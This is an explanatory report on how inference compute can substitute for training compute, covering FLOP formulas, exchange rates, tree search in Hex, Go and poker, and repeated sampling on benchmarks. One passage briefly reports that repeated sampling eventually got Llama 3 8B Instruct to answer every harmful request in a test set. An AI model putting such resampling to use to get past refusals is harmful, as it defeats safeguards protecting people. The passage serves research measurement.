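# Trading inference compute for training compute to reach a capability level

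## Training compute, inference compute and the exchange rate between them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use computing power for training and inference. In training, a developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model and gradually adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. The developer trains the model once, but each use of it takes additional computing power.

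Models trained with more compute generally perform better, and the same model generally performs better when its user allows it several attempts or a long stretch of written reasoning. A developer can therefore reach a given level of performance by training a model with more compute and having it answer briefly, or by training one with less and using much more compute on each answer. This substitution has limits, which matter for regulation as well as engineering. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses training compute as a sign of how capable a model is likely to be. That sign becomes less reliable if a model trained with less compute can catch up by using more at inference.

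### How to count the compute

Researchers measure compute in FLOP. One FLOP is an arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training totals have more than twenty digits, so researchers compare them in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. A run of 10^25 FLOP is one OOM larger than a run of 10^24.

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Their count, N, measures the model's size. Software splits text into tokens, often words or parts of words, before the model processes it. D is the number of training tokens.

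Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the way of counting that most researchers still use. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the product to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, or about 2N FLOP per token. Training needs this forward pass and also a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much. Each training token therefore costs 2N + 4N = 6N, which gives two approximations:

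- training compute ≈ 6ND FLOP
- inference compute ≈ 2N FLOP per token

Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens, for instance, took about 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 = 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The example comes from the European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an annex to its guidelines on the AI Act. The annex accepts this formula for large models of the standard design and allows developers a 30% margin of error.

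The 6ND formula is usually close to a detailed count of training compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compares it with an operation-by-operation count for six models of between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and finds differences of 10% at most. For the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%. Errors of this size hardly matter when comparing amounts of compute that differ by a factor of ten or a hundred.

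A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, but runs only a few of them on any one token. N should therefore include only the active parameters, as Erben and colleagues advise. The research organisation Epoch AI applies the same rule in *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models.

The 2N estimate is too low for very long texts, because the standard design also compares each token with the other tokens in the text, and the compute this takes per token grows with the text's length. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, it equals the 2N term once the text is twelve times as long as the model's width (how many values represent each token inside the model). Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, has a width of 8,192, so the two are equal at about 98,000 tokens. A single chain of reasoning longer than that would take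 more than twice the compute of the 2N estimate, while many short attempts with the same total number of tokens would take less than twice.

### Equal performance at different mixes of compute

An equal-performance curve connects models that reach the same score on a set of test problems using different amounts of training and inference compute. Training compute is on the horizontal axis and inference compute per task is on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. The curve slopes downwards because a model with more training needs less inference for the same score.

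The exchange rate is the steepness of the curve, or the number of orders of magnitude (OOM) of extra inference compute that make up for one OOM less training compute. At a rate of 1, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs ten times the inference compute. At a rate of 2, it needs a hundred times as much, so a low rate favours developers who are reducing training compute. In an essay on the economics of training a model once and running many copies, Epoch AI writes the relation as f(T, I) = f(T/x, I·x^c), where f is the output from training compute T and inference compute I. Dividing T by any factor x leaves the output unchanged if I is multiplied by x^c, and the exponent c is the exchange rate.

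No real curve keeps one slope indefinitely. The span is the stretch over which the exchange works, before more of one kind of compute stops replacing the other. Some of its limits are obvious: nobody can draw less than one answer from a model, so a technique that consists of drawing many answers has a fixed starting point. Others follow from the way models learn. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the following law to the loss L, a measure of the model's error in predicting text:

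L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is error that no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training data grow. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results of training runs. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report for Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) turned this law into an equal-performance curve. Since inference compute per token is I = 2N and training compute is T = 6ND, they replaced N with I/2 and D with T/(3I). If L is held fixed while T increases, the data term falls towards zero, so a smaller model, which needs less inference compute, can reach the same loss. The curve flattens as the model approaches the size at which the size term alone accounts for all the error above E, because no amount of data would let a smaller model reach that loss.

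Overtraining means training a smaller model on more data than is optimal for the training budget alone. It saves inference compute but cannot save training compute, because a model with the ideal balance of size and data already reaches its loss with the least training compute. On Villalobos and Atkinson's fit, a developer could save about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) of inference compute by adding 1.2 OOM of training compute before reaching their cutoff, a marginal rate of 6 to 1. At that rate, saving one more OOM of either kind of compute would require six OOM of the other.

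### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to find how large a model a given training budget should produce. They found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Their estimates come to about 20 training tokens per parameter, which became a rule of thumb. If a model with N parameters trains on D = 20N tokens, training compute is 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so the budget determines the model's size. The table compares two such models, using assumed numbers of tokens per task.

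| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Parameters | 91 billion | 289 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.8 trillion | 5.8 trillion |
| Inference compute per token | 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP | 5.8 × 10^11 FLOP |
| Tokens needed for the task | 250,000 | 10,000 |
| Inference compute for the task | 4.6 × 10^16 FLOP | 5.8 × 10^15 FLOP |

The smaller model needs 25 times as many tokens (1.4 OOM) but only about 8 times as many FLOP (0.9 OOM), because each of its tokens takes less compute. A tenfold increase in training compute is split between data and size, so the larger model has √10, or about 3.2, times the parameters and uses about 3.2 times as many FLOP per token. The exchange rate for this pair of models is therefore 1.4 in tokens and 0.9 in FLOP. The two figures differ by half an OOM for each OOM of training compute, as long as both models follow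 the 20-to-1 rule.

The difference changes for models that depart from the rule. A model trained with the same 10^24 FLOP but on 200 tokens per parameter would have about 29 billion parameters, a tenth of the larger model's size. If it also needed 250,000 tokens for the task, it would use only 2.5 times as many FLOP as the larger model, and the rate in FLOP would fall to 0.4 while the rate in tokens stayed at 1.4. Anyone comparing published exchange rates has to check which unit the researchers used and how large the models were.

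The variation is realistic, since developers often overtrain the smaller members of a model family. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied which model a developer should train when planning to draw many answers per question. They fitted curves to 106 models, using the same 6ND and 2N approximations, and held the inference budget constant so that smaller models could make more attempts. The best choice was a much smaller model, trained on far more data, than the 20-to-1 rule recommends. All of their models had fewer than one billion parameters, so the size of the shift at 10^24 FLOP is an extrapolation.

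### One task or hundreds of millions

The larger model in the table takes 9 × 10^24 more FLOP to train, but the smaller one takes about 4 × 10^16 more FLOP each time it performs the task. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that the smaller model uses less total compute until it has performed the task roughly 230 million times.

A company with 300 million users, each setting one such task a day, would pass that point in about eighteen hours, while a small group running one task a minute would need about 430 years. The exchange rate is the same for both, because multiplying each model's inference compute by the same number of tasks doesn't change their ratio. But they differ in which end of the curve takes less total compute. Someone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can obtain and run) spends no compute on training, so only the 4.6 × 10^16 FLOP for the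 task matters.

Generating one token takes far less compute than training the model. Villalobos and Atkinson give a rule of thumb that the number of FLOP per token is about the square root of the number used in training. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and takes about 3 × 10^11 per token. However, inference for all users combined can take more compute than training. Villalobos and Atkinson imagined 300 million people each sending one 1,000-token query a day to a model of GPT-3's size. That adds up to 110 trillion tokens a year, which would take around ten times as much compute as training the model with the ideal amount of data.

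Developers who expect such demand have a reason to use more compute for training and less for each answer. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives the example of a laboratory that uses 1 zettaFLOP (10^21 FLOP) for training and 100 for inference across all its users. At an exchange rate of 1, it could increase training tenfold and cut inference tenfold, reducing the total from 101 zettaFLOP to 20, and its users would notice no difference. For a general exchange rate c, total compute is lowest when training compute equals c times total inference compute. This means an even split at a rate of 1 and two-thirds for training at a rate of 2. The result holds only while the laboratory stays within the span, and it assumes the laboratory can predict demand.

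Villalobos and Atkinson inferred from the same incentive that models sold to the public probably sit towards the low-inference end of their curves. If so, a user with few tasks could add inference compute to get better performance than the ordinary product gives.

### The first general estimate

In July 2023, a few months after the release of GPT-4, Villalobos and Atkinson made the first attempt to estimate how much compute could be traded between training and inference in general. They examined five techniques: varying the balance between model size and training data, searching ahead in games, pruning (deleting parameters that contribute little), repeated sampling, and chain of thought, in which the model generates intermediate steps before its answer. For most of these, they fitted curves to other researchers' published results. The table below gives their conclusions for models of that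 time, with the last column calculated by simple division.

| Kind of task | Training compute saved | Inference compute added | Implied exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks, unless they need specific facts or very narrow skills | about 1 OOM | 1–2 OOM | 1–2 |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning, or that split into easier parts | about 2 OOM | 2–3 OOM | 1–1.5 |
| Tasks with answers that are cheap to check and many cheap parallel attempts | 3–4 OOM | 5–6 OOM | about 1.3–2 |

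The exchange rates are similar across the rows, but the spans differ. When answers are easy to check, inference compute can replace more training compute, though at no better a rate. An exchange worth 2 OOM of training compute is already considerable, since Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that GPT-3 and GPT-4 are about that far apart, leaving aside improvements in algorithms. They had seen the widest span only in programming problems and formal mathematics. They expected few economically important tasks to have the necessary features, but named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions.

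They also estimated that a developer could use overtraining or pruning to cut inference compute by at least 1 OOM in exchange for 1 to 2 OOM more training compute. In either direction, saving one OOM of one kind of compute usually requires increasing the other by somewhat more than one OOM.

Villalobos and Atkinson expected combined techniques to save less than the sum of their separate savings. Overtraining and pruning both reduce the number of parameters, so a developer who has used one has less to gain from the other. Tree search and repeated sampling both run the model many times, and probably overlap in the same way. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to save around 2 to 3 OOM in all, with little benefit from a third technique, except again on tasks where answers are easy to check. In the board game Hex, the savings from two techniques came close to adding up in full, but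 they considered this a special case.

These ranges rest more on informed judgement than on measurement. The evidence on games came from Hex alone and the evidence on pruning came from image recognition, while "most language tasks" is far broader than anything the two researchers tested. They were least sure of the bottom row of the table and said they had low confidence in its wide span. The figure of six OOM comes from a curve for AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, which they extended over twice the range of the data behind it. For Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, taking more samples eventually stopped raising the share of problems with at least one correct answer. If the same happens to AlphaCode at higher sample counts, they wrote, their model of the curve is invalid.

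The later Epoch AI analysis of laboratory budgets rounded the general finding to one OOM for one OOM, explicitly for simplicity, and the essay on running many copies puts c at around 1 "with substantial uncertainty". Both figures rest on the 2023 work, so they add no independent support to it. Villalobos and Atkinson gave no figure for chain of thought. In 2023, users could either apply the technique or not, but they could not adjust how much of it to use, so there was no curve to fit. Reasoning models, which developers train to produce long chains of thought, have since made the amount adjustable, and rates have now been measured on current systems.

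## Search in board games

A board game program can choose its move immediately, or it can first look ahead to see what might follow each move. Looking further ahead takes more inference compute and usually gives better moves from the same trained network. Researchers can control exactly how much a program looks ahead and can run thousands of games between programs with few resources, so board games are a good place to measure how far inference compute can replace training compute.

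### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Most of the evidence comes from programs that use Monte Carlo tree search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the version in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move, which serves as a first guess at the best ones, and a value, which estimates the current player's chance of winning.

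The search builds a tree whose nodes are positions and whose branches are moves. For each move a from a position s, the program stores the network's probability P(s,a), the number of times the search has tried the move, N(s,a), and the average value of the positions that followed, Q(s,a). It then repeats three steps, and each repetition is one simulation:

1. **Select.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest Q(s,a) + U(s,a), then does the same from the next position, until it reaches one that the network has not yet evaluated.
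2. **Expand and evaluate.** The program runs the network once on the new position and adds its moves and their probabilities to the tree.
3. **Back up.** The program adds one to the count of every move along the path and includes the new value in their averages.

The term U(s,a) directs the search towards moves that look promising but have had few trials:

U(s,a) = c · P(s,a) · √(total visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s,a))

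Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried move A 80 times and move B 19 times. The network gave A a probability of 0.6 and B only 0.1, but B's average value is 0.55 and A's is 0.50. The sums are 0.57 for A and 0.60 for B, so the next simulation follows B. The network's probabilities matter most at the start, and the results of the search gradually outweigh them. After the last simulation, the program plays the move it tried most often.

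Each simulation runs the network about once, so inference compute per move is roughly the number of nodes multiplied by the compute for one run. With a single node there is no search, and the program plays the move with the highest probability under the network. A tree of 1,000 nodes takes three orders of magnitude more compute.

### Elo ratings

Researchers measure playing strength in Elo points. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) gives the standard formula, in which a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score per game of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 200 points gives about 76%, and a lead of 400 gives about 91%. Only rating differences matter, so researchers can set the zero point anywhere. The system also assumes that if player A beats B and B beats C, then A will beat C. That assumption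 fails in games like rock-paper-scissors, where the ratings don't reliably predict who will win.

### Jones's experiments with Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studies Hex because changing the size of the board makes the game easier or harder. Jones used AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero's method, to train about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Training took about 500 hours on graphics cards, and Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the models. He ran about 700 million matches between snapshots to rate them. He set the rating of MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, at zero, so weaker players have negative ratings.

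With 64 nodes in every search, each OOM of training compute added about 500 Elo points until the models approached perfect play. Jones then took snapshots from the 9×9 board and varied their search from 1 to 512 nodes. Ten times more training compute cut the inference compute needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to one node. This is an exchange rate of about 1.2 OOM of inference compute per OOM of training compute.

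Jones was surprised that test-time compute and training compute could so easily replace each other, because he had thought of test-time compute as much smaller in amount. He capped his 9×9 training runs at 10^17 FLOP. A network that can learn perfect play on that board takes about 500,000 FLOP per forward pass, so a 512-node search with it takes about 2.6 × 10^8 FLOP per move. On reflection, Jones suggested that this is because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. He did not test this explanation separately.

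Jones also noticed that a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. The same would happen if each player drew random numbers, with twice as many draws for the player with twice the compute, and the highest number won. Neumann and Gros later calculated that in Jones's data, the win rate rises somewhat more steeply with compute than it would in this lottery. In their own experiments with Connect Four and Pentago, another game of lining up tokens, the relation was much flatter. Ten times more training compute added about 220 Elo points, less than half the figure for Hex. They could not explain the difference, though they suggested it might come from the choice of games or the design of the networks. They did not vary the search at test time, so the exchange rate between training compute and test-time compute has not been measured for these games.

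### Why the rate changes with strength

Villalobos and Atkinson, whose general estimates appeared in the previous section, repeated and extended Jones's measurements. Villalobos and Atkinson fitted the following formula, in which C is training compute, M is the number of nodes and E is a constant:

Elo = E + σ₁(log C) + σ₂(log M)

Each σ stands for an S-curve, which starts nearly flat, rises steeply and then levels off. As search or training compute increases, performance therefore improves little at first, then quickly, and then hardly at all.

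The exchange rate at any point is the slope of the training curve divided by the slope of the search curve. If one OOM of training adds 400 Elo points and one OOM of search adds 250, replacing that OOM of training takes 1.6 OOM of search. This rate measures search in nodes. As with tokens, the rate in FLOP is lower if the less-trained network is also smaller.

| Strength of play | Inference compute added | Training compute saved | Exchange rate |
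|---|---|---|---|
| Low | about 1.6 OOM | 1 OOM | 1.6 |
| High | about 1.1 OOM | 1.6 OOM | 0.7 |
| Perfect | none | none | no exchange |

The rate falls at high strength because the training curve levels off first. In this fit, larger networks alone could not get past about −500 Elo, where a perfect opponent would score about 95%. Further progress required searching more nodes, so a modest amount of search could replace a large amount of training. At perfect play, both curves have to be near their tops, so extra compute of one kind cannot make up for too little of the other.

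Jones's single figure of 1.2 lies between these two rates, but it does not independently support them, because Villalobos and Atkinson used his code and data and studied the same game. The levelling-off also occurs outside Hex. Neumann and Gros saw Elo scores flatten near perfect play in both of their games as training compute increased.

### Go and chess

AlphaGo Zero offers a comparison at much larger scale. Silver and colleagues trained it for 40 days, then entered both the full program and its network without search in a tournament with five seconds per move. The full program was rated 5,185 and the network alone 3,055. By the Elo formula, that 2,130-point gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

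Searching 1,600 nodes took about 0.4 seconds during training, so five seconds would allow up to 20,000 nodes, or perhaps half that with the larger network used in the tournament. This is about four orders of magnitude more inference compute than running the network once, so the average gain is roughly 500 Elo points per order of magnitude. Silver and colleagues did not test how much more training the network would need to reach the same rating without search, so this result doesn't give an exchange rate between training and inference compute.

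Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was still rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the earlier version that beat the European champion in 2015 and ran its search on 176 graphics processors. Better training had replaced nearly all of that search, although the network design and training method had improved too.

Researchers have also trained chess networks to choose moves without search. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, discuss one such project, in which Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on annotated human games. The networks solved chess puzzles better when all positions appeared equally often in the training data than when common positions appeared more often, as they do in real play. This fits Jones's explanation, since training has to divide a network's limited capacity among many positions, and how it does so affects how well the network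 plays.

Neumann and Gros found a more extreme case in Checkers and Oware, an African board game. Beyond a certain size, larger networks played worse, even though every network searched the same number of nodes. The larger networks judged late-game positions better but were worse at judging the more important early ones. Past that size, training a larger network would not have reduced the search needed to play equally well.

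### Poker and Noam Brown's comparison

The most widely repeated claim about search comes from Noam Brown, who built leading poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University and later worked on reasoning models at OpenAI. Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, the hosts' notes to an interview with him, equates one unit of test-time compute with making the model 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. Brown's lecture slides, *RL for LLMs* (2026), illustrate the value of search with AlphaGo Zero and a 2017 poker paper.

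Poker is harder to search than Go because the players cannot see each other's cards. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) explains the difficulty with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any round involving scissors counts double. The best strategy is to play rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who plays this way, all three choices have an average value of zero, so a program that looks one move ahead and compares values cannot work out the right proportions. The researchers solved this by letting the opponent choose among several strategies at the point where the search stops, which forces the program to find a move that holds up against all of them.

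In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) studied three simplified forms of Texas hold'em. They first computed a coarse strategy for each game by solving a smaller version of it, in which the program sorts similar hands into buckets and plays every hand in a bucket the same way. They then measured how much a perfect opponent could win against it, in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand. The table shows the results using their best search method for the coarse strategy. Lower numbers are better.

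| Game | 200 buckets, no search | 200 buckets, with search | Most buckets tested, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 88.7 | 9.6 | 9.1 (30,000 buckets) |
| Large flop hold'em | 283.7 | 49.1 | 41.4 (30,000 buckets) |
| Turn hold'em | 684.6 | 113.3 | 345.5 (20,000 buckets) |

In the first two games, search helped almost as much as making the strategy 150 times finer. In the third, it helped more than making the strategy 100 times finer, but the table doesn't show how much more. These figures measure the strategy's size, not the compute needed to produce it, and they don't by themselves establish a factor of thousands.

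Brown, Sandholm and Amos come closer to that factor with Modicum, a program for full two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. They spent 700 core hours on its basic strategy (a core hour is one processor core running for an hour). They tested it against Slumbot, which had taken about 250,000 core hours, and Baby Tartanian8, which had taken about 2 million. Both looked up their moves in a precomputed table. Without search, Modicum lost to Slumbot by 11 thousandths of a big blind per hand and to Baby Tartanian8 by 57. With search, it beat Slumbot by 11 and Baby Tartanian8 by 6.

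Search therefore allowed Modicum to beat programs that used about 360 and 2,900 times as much precomputation. Some of that saving may come from other differences between the programs, and the win over Baby Tartanian8 was narrow, with a margin of error of 5. Core hours also don't include the work of adapting the method to a new game. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) points out that a researcher has to build Modicum's way of evaluating positions by hand each time, and that it comes with few guarantees.

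Modicum took about 20 seconds on four cores to play a whole hand. Even if all four cores ran the whole time, it would have to play about 90 million hands before its searches used as much computing time as Baby Tartanian8's preparation.

A multiplier such as 10,000 and an exchange rate near 1 can describe the same trade, although the multiplier sounds far more favourable. Brown's comparison starts from almost no inference compute, and AlphaGo Zero's search used about 10,000 times as much compute as its network alone. If that search replaced a thousandfold increase in training compute, the exchange rate would be four orders of magnitude of inference compute for three of training compute, or about 1.3, close to Jones's result for Hex.

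### How much carries over to language

Search in these games relies on an exact simulator. AlphaGo Zero uses the complete rules of Go to work out the position after any sequence of moves. Some language tasks come close to this. A proof assistant, a program that checks formal mathematics, can report exactly what remains to be proved after each step, and running a piece of code shows its result. But a model planning a negotiation or a laboratory experiment has to predict how people or materials will respond, and its errors can build up as it looks further ahead.

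In poker, search can make a program much easier to exploit if it wrongly predicts how the opponent plays. In large flop hold'em with 30,000 buckets, the simplest search method assumed that the opponent had followed the precomputed strategy up to that point, and the program became almost ten times easier to exploit than it was without search. Brown and Sandholm avoided this problem with methods that allow for the opponent playing differently.

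Games also have a clear result. Training can check the network's estimates against the result of each finished game, and the search can score any line that reaches the end. Formal proofs and programming problems with good tests can be checked in a similar way. Essays and business plans have no such check, so a search through possible versions can only be as good as the estimate of quality that guides it.

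Feedback in games is also quick. Connect Four games lasted about 25 moves on average in Neumann and Gros's experiments, and AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself in 40 days, about eight per second. A model can practise short programming problems at a comparable pace, but a scientific project may take months to produce an outcome. A search can still use estimated values in the meantime, but it will have few finished projects to learn those estimates from.

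A language model also has far more choices at each step, since it picks each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, while a player on a 9×9 Hex board has at most 81 moves. Researchers therefore search over whole steps of reasoning. In Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 technique by Yao and colleagues, the model proposes several possible next steps and the search continues from the better ones. Villalobos and Atkinson found that its accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of nodes, much as playing strength does over the middle of its S-curve. They gave no exchange rate between training and inference compute for either Tree of Thoughts or chain of thought.

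The Hex formula may also be a poor guide to weak language models. It adds the benefit of search to the benefit of training, so searching a given number of nodes gains a weak network as many Elo points as a strong one. But Latent Space reports that reasoning in language models could only have worked after GPT-4. If so, a language model needs a certain amount of training before extra inference compute helps much, and no amount of search would make up for having less.

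## Repeated sampling and the share of problems solved

The simplest way to use more inference compute with a language model is to give it the same problem many times, which is called repeated sampling. The model picks each token partly at random, so its answers vary, and one may be right even if most are wrong. Repeated sampling needs no search tree or simulator, but the user needs a way to recognise a correct answer.

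### Coverage and pass@k

Coverage, also called pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. It assumes a perfect check on every answer, so it is an upper limit on what a user can achieve when checking is difficult.

To estimate coverage, researchers make n attempts at each problem, where n is at least k, and count the correct ones, s. They then calculate the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n would include a correct one, and average it over all the problems:

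pass@k = average of [1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct and k is 3, there are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers. The estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the formula for independent attempts gives 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Estimates from this shortcut are too low on average.

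If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success after 1,000 attempts and needs about 2,995 for a 95% chance. Every additional 2,300 or so attempts cut the chance of failure tenfold. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts reaches 95% after 299, so a model with ten times the success rate needs about a tenth as many attempts.

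### Why a set of problems improves more slowly

Problems in a test set vary widely in difficulty. The table shows an invented test set with five groups of equal size, in which the chance of solving a problem per attempt ranges from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000.

| Attempts per problem | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 2% |
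| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 15% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 75% |

Each group goes from mostly unsolved to almost fully solved within about a 100-fold increase in attempts. The share of the whole set that is solved rises by only about 20 percentage points for every tenfold increase, because the newly solved problems come mainly from one more group each time.

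If each group were half the size of the next easier one, the unsolved share would instead roughly halve with every tenfold increase in attempts. It would follow a power law, proportional to k^−α, with α about 0.3. The larger α is, the faster the unsolved share falls.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that this explanation is general. After k attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with a success rate below about 1/k. If the share of problems with a success rate below p shrinks in proportion to p^α as p approaches zero, the unsolved share falls in proportion to k^−α. They also proved the converse under mild assumptions, so a lasting power law implies that the set contains many problems with tiny success rates. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) derives the same kind of law for the special case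 in which difficulty follows a Beta distribution.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation on 128 mathematics problems with the Pythia models, a family of small open-weight models. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average over all the problems followed a power law. They found an exception in data on attempts to make models answer harmful requests. Llama 3 8B Instruct answered every request within the permitted number of attempts. Because no very hard requests were left over, its average success rate rose faster than it would under a power law.

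### The Large Language Monkeys experiments

The main study of repeated sampling is by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*. (The lead author is Bradley Brown, not the Noam Brown who built poker programs.) They used five sets of problems:

- **GSM8K:** 128 school mathematics problems in words.
- **MATH:** 128 harder mathematics problems.
- **MiniF2F-MATH:** 130 mathematical statements to prove in Lean, a formal language with an automatic proof checker.
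- **CodeContests:** 140 problems from programming competitions, with test cases.
- **SWE-bench Lite:** 300 real faults and requests from software projects, with each project's own tests.

On the first four benchmarks, they made 10,000 attempts per problem with the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 Instruct. SWE-bench Lite needs longer texts than those models could handle, so they used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, with software that let it search and edit files. Each attempt on SWE-bench Lite is a whole working session, and they limited attempts to 250 per issue. They also tested smaller models on MATH and CodeContests.

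| Model | Task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| All eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

The best published single-attempt score on SWE-bench Lite at the time was 43%, from a system that combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o alone beat the three Llama and DeepSeek models on every task with one attempt each, but all three exceeded its single-attempt score with enough attempts.

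The Pythia-160M result on MATH needs some caution because Brown and colleagues graded only the final answer, so a model could score by guessing. They examined 105 correct answers from the much stronger Llama 3 8B Instruct on GSM8K and found valid reasoning in over 90%. They did not report a similar check for Pythia-160M, which has one-fiftieth as many parameters and was tested on harder problems. Guessing is much less likely to produce a valid Lean proof or a program that passes its tests.

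### The fitted law

Brown and colleagues fitted their coverage curves with an exponentiated power law, in which c is coverage and k is the number of attempts:

c = exp(ak^b)

Both a and b are negative for a curve that starts low and rises towards 100%. The constant a sets coverage at one attempt, and b sets how quickly the curve rises. For SWE-bench Lite, the curve through the two scores in the table has a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21. If coverage continued to follow that curve, 2,500 attempts per issue would solve about 70% of the issues.

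The form of the law comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which used a similar one to relate success on coding problems to training compute. The law fits most of the curves, though less exactly than scaling laws for training do. The worst fit is on MiniF2F-MATH, where the curve for Llama 3 8B Instruct clearly departs from the law.

*DecompRL* (2026), a paper on generating code in modules, gives one interpretation of the formula. If the logarithm of the number of attempts measures a problem's difficulty, the formula means that difficulty follows a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random quantities. For instance, a problem might be difficult in several separate ways, with the worst of them determining how many attempts it takes.

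The formula also implies that coverage eventually reaches 100%, which the data cannot establish. A problem with no success in 10,000 attempts could have a success rate of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a trillion. Schaeffer and colleagues partly address this by fitting a distribution to the success rates of all the problems, including those with no successes. In tests on artificial data, their method estimated the exponent as accurately as the usual curve fit did, while using two to four orders of magnitude less inference compute. It still assumes that the hardest problems follow the same pattern as the others.

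### Reading an exchange rate from the curves

Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of attempts and found that models from the same family had curves of nearly the same shape, shifted sideways. In the fitted law, these models have about the same value of b but different values of a. So if a smaller model needs 30 times as many attempts as a larger one in the same family to reach 20% coverage, it also needs about 30 times as many to reach 40%.

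The size of the shift gives an exchange rate between inference compute and training compute. Llama 3 70B has 8.75 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, so each token takes about 8.75 times as much inference compute. If two models of these sizes are trained on the same text, their training compute differs by the same factor, or 0.94 OOM. The table shows what different shifts would mean for this pair, assuming answers of equal length.

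| Attempts the smaller model needs for each attempt by the larger | Exchange rate in attempts | Exchange rate in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| 8.75 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 30 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

When both models are trained on the same amount of text, the rate in FLOP is always 1 lower than the rate in attempts. A negative rate in FLOP means the smaller model reaches the same coverage with less training compute and less inference compute. The larger model could still be better for someone who can submit only one answer or has no good way to check several.

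Brown and colleagues compared the two Llama models at equal inference FLOP. The 8B model had higher coverage than the 70B at every budget on MATH, GSM8K and MiniF2F-MATH, so the shift on those tasks was below the break-even factor of about nine. On CodeContests, the 70B model had higher coverage at almost every budget. The exchange rate between two models therefore depends on the task, even among tasks with automatic checks, such as CodeContests and MiniF2F-MATH.

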